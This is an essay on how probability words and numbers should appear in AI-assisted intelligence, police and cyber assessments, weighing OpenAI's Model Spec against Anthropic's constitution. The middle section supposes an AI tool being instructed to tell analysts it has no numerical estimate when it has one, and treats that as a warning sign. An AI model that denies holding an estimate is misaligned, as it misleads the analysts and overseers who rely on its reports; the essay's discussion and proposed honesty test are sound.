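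In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, describes a wider change in how agencies work. He divides it into six components and proposes investments and policy changes to support them. He warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete without change. His earlier article on the subject, *Agile Analysis*, set out a seven-step process in which analysts and collection specialists work with data engineers and software developers.

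If an assessment becomes a piece of software, it can store the likelihood as a single value and display it in the form each reader uses. An American reader could see "unlikely", a NATO reader could see the term from NATO's scale, and an evaluator could see 22%, without anyone rewriting the judgement. But an error in the stored value or the conversion table would appear in every version, so agencies would have to test the code as carefully as they review text.

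The former analyst who proposed four bands in The Cipher Brief suggests a more modest use for AI, in which analysts reach their own view first, then ask a model with access to the same reporting for its likelihood and discuss the difference. To demonstrate, he asked ChatGPT to rate the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine on his scale, and it answered "Possible (30–50%)". For the Varn Strait, it would be useful to discuss why the analyst said 30% and the tool said 22%. A coarse scale could hide that disagreement, so the comparison works better with numbers, even if the published assessment uses only a word.

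### Is it honest to call 57% "likely"?

ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%, so a tool that estimates 57% can correctly write "likely" and still mislead its readers. A reader who assumes the middle of the band will overestimate the chance by about 10 points, and one who takes the word in its ordinary sense, at about 75%, will overestimate it by 18.

Human analysts do the same thing whenever they think an event is slightly more probable than not and choose the prescribed word. But they may not have an exact figure in mind, whereas the tool has computed one and the draft omits it. Still, printing 57% makes the draft only slightly more honest if the tool's estimates are poorly calibrated or change by several points from run to run.

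Whether "likely" is deceptive depends mostly on who is reading and what they can find out. If readers know the table and can get the number on request, the word is a shared convention for rounding the estimate. It becomes deceptive if the tool tells an analyst who asks that it has no more precise estimate, or if an official chooses the word because readers will take it to mean 75%.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five core values in the October 2026 version is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely.

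The Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. An agency that configures an analysis tool is the developer, and its analysts are the users. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Guidelines are still weak defaults that a model can set aside when the context implies it should. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier version made "Do not lie" a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" a guideline, which is weaker.

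An agency's instruction to use the lexicon is therefore well within what a developer can ask for. Even if the model thinks readers would be better off with "57%", it should not substitute that for "likely". Mowshowitz quotes the new Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". But under the Spec, models should also point out consequences that people may have overlooked. A model that followed both parts would write "likely" in the draft and tell the analyst separately that its estimate is 57%, only two points above the band for "roughly even chance".

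Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is stricter about honesty. The January 2026 version treats it as close to an absolute rule. It says Claude should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and it should generally avoid deliberate vagueness. Calling a 57% chance "likely" comes close to breaking these rules if the reader will take the word to mean 75%.

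Two other parts of the constitution, however, support using the agency's standard vocabulary in a draft. First, Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and a government clearly has one for requiring its standard vocabulary. (An operator is the organisation that builds a product on the model, much like OpenAI's "developer".) Second, the honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning the model's own first-person claims. In a draft that says "we assess", the claim belongs to the agency, which has defined its terms. But anything the tool tells the analyst about its own estimate is a sincere assertion, so it has to be accurate.

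Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. Under both documents, the tool handles an ordinary draft in much the same way, using the prescribed word and giving the number when the analyst asks.

The constitution and the Spec might differ if an agency instructed the tool to tell analysts that it had no numerical estimate. Under the constitution, Claude could decline to give the number but should not deny having one. The Spec is less clear, at least if "Do not lie" is still a user-level rule, because a developer's instructions rank above a user's. An agency has no good reason to give such an instruction, and overseers should treat one as a warning sign.

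These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) introduced a test suite the company built to measure how well its models follow the spec. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so a version built for government could follow different guidance. An agency can run its own test by telling the tool to use only lexicon terms in drafts, then asking it for the number behind each term and comparing its answers with the recorded estimates.

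### Different products need different formats

A warning notice has to reach people quickly, and it often concerns an event that will probably not happen. Suppose a navy can spend 15 on preparations that would prevent a loss of 100 if Kestria closes the strait. It should prepare if the chance of closure is above 15%, so an estimate of 22% justifies the cost. If the tool had run only once and given 18%, preparing would still be justified, but the notice would say "very unlikely". A commander who took that to mean 12.5%, the middle of the band, would not prepare.

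A warning should give the numerical probability beside the probability term, so that readers do not dismiss the risk. It should also name the development that would raise the estimate most, such as the minelayers leaving port. The Cipher Brief points out that prompt warning conflicts with rigour and completeness, so the full record may have to follow later. The warning should still include the average estimate from several runs, since the tool can produce it in minutes.

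A long-range estimate is almost the opposite case, because little evidence supports a figure as precise as "22%" for events five or ten years away. The analyst also can't extend the short-range figure. A 22% chance in every 90-day period would add up to about 63% over a year and near certainty over ten, but the 22% reflects a particular dispute that may end in April. The agency should still store the number, but the published text should use the probability word and spend its space on assumptions and on the events that would change the outlook.

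A police assessment that supporters are "likely" to cause disorder can keep thousands of them out of a stadium, though they may never see the assessment. The force may have to defend it in court or before a parliamentary committee. ICD 203 does not apply, and the councillors and event organisers who read the assessment may never have seen a probability lexicon. The police should therefore print the probability band beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", and explain that the band defines the word. A numeric estimate is reasonable if it comes from a record of comparable events and the assessment describes them.

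Estimates about a named person need more caution, because a figure from a broad group may be weak evidence about that individual. The record of sources matters even more, since the invented match would have remained in the Birmingham assessment whether its uncertainty was expressed in words or numbers.

Cyber threat reports are the best suited to numerical probabilities, at least when they predict attacks, because many of the events are frequent and their outcomes are known within weeks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by the industry group FIRST, already publishes a daily probability that attackers will exploit each known software flaw within the next 30 days. Security teams can feed these probabilities into software that ranks which flaws to fix first, which requires a number rather than a word like "unlikely".

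Some cyber reports follow the intelligence standards. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* explains how its analysts use ICD 203's seven probability bands in reports for American state and local governments. They often replace "very" with "highly", but "highly likely" is not a term in ICD 203. An AI tool that learned from these reports could use it in a draft that has to follow the directive.

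Percentages are harder to justify when a cyber report judges who carried out an attack, because false clues and unsolved cases leave little record of how accurate a tool has been. A likelihood word and a separate statement about the evidence are more useful in these reports. The Center for Internet Security bases its confidence levels on the number, variety and reliability of the sources, and warns that even a high-confidence judgement is not certain.
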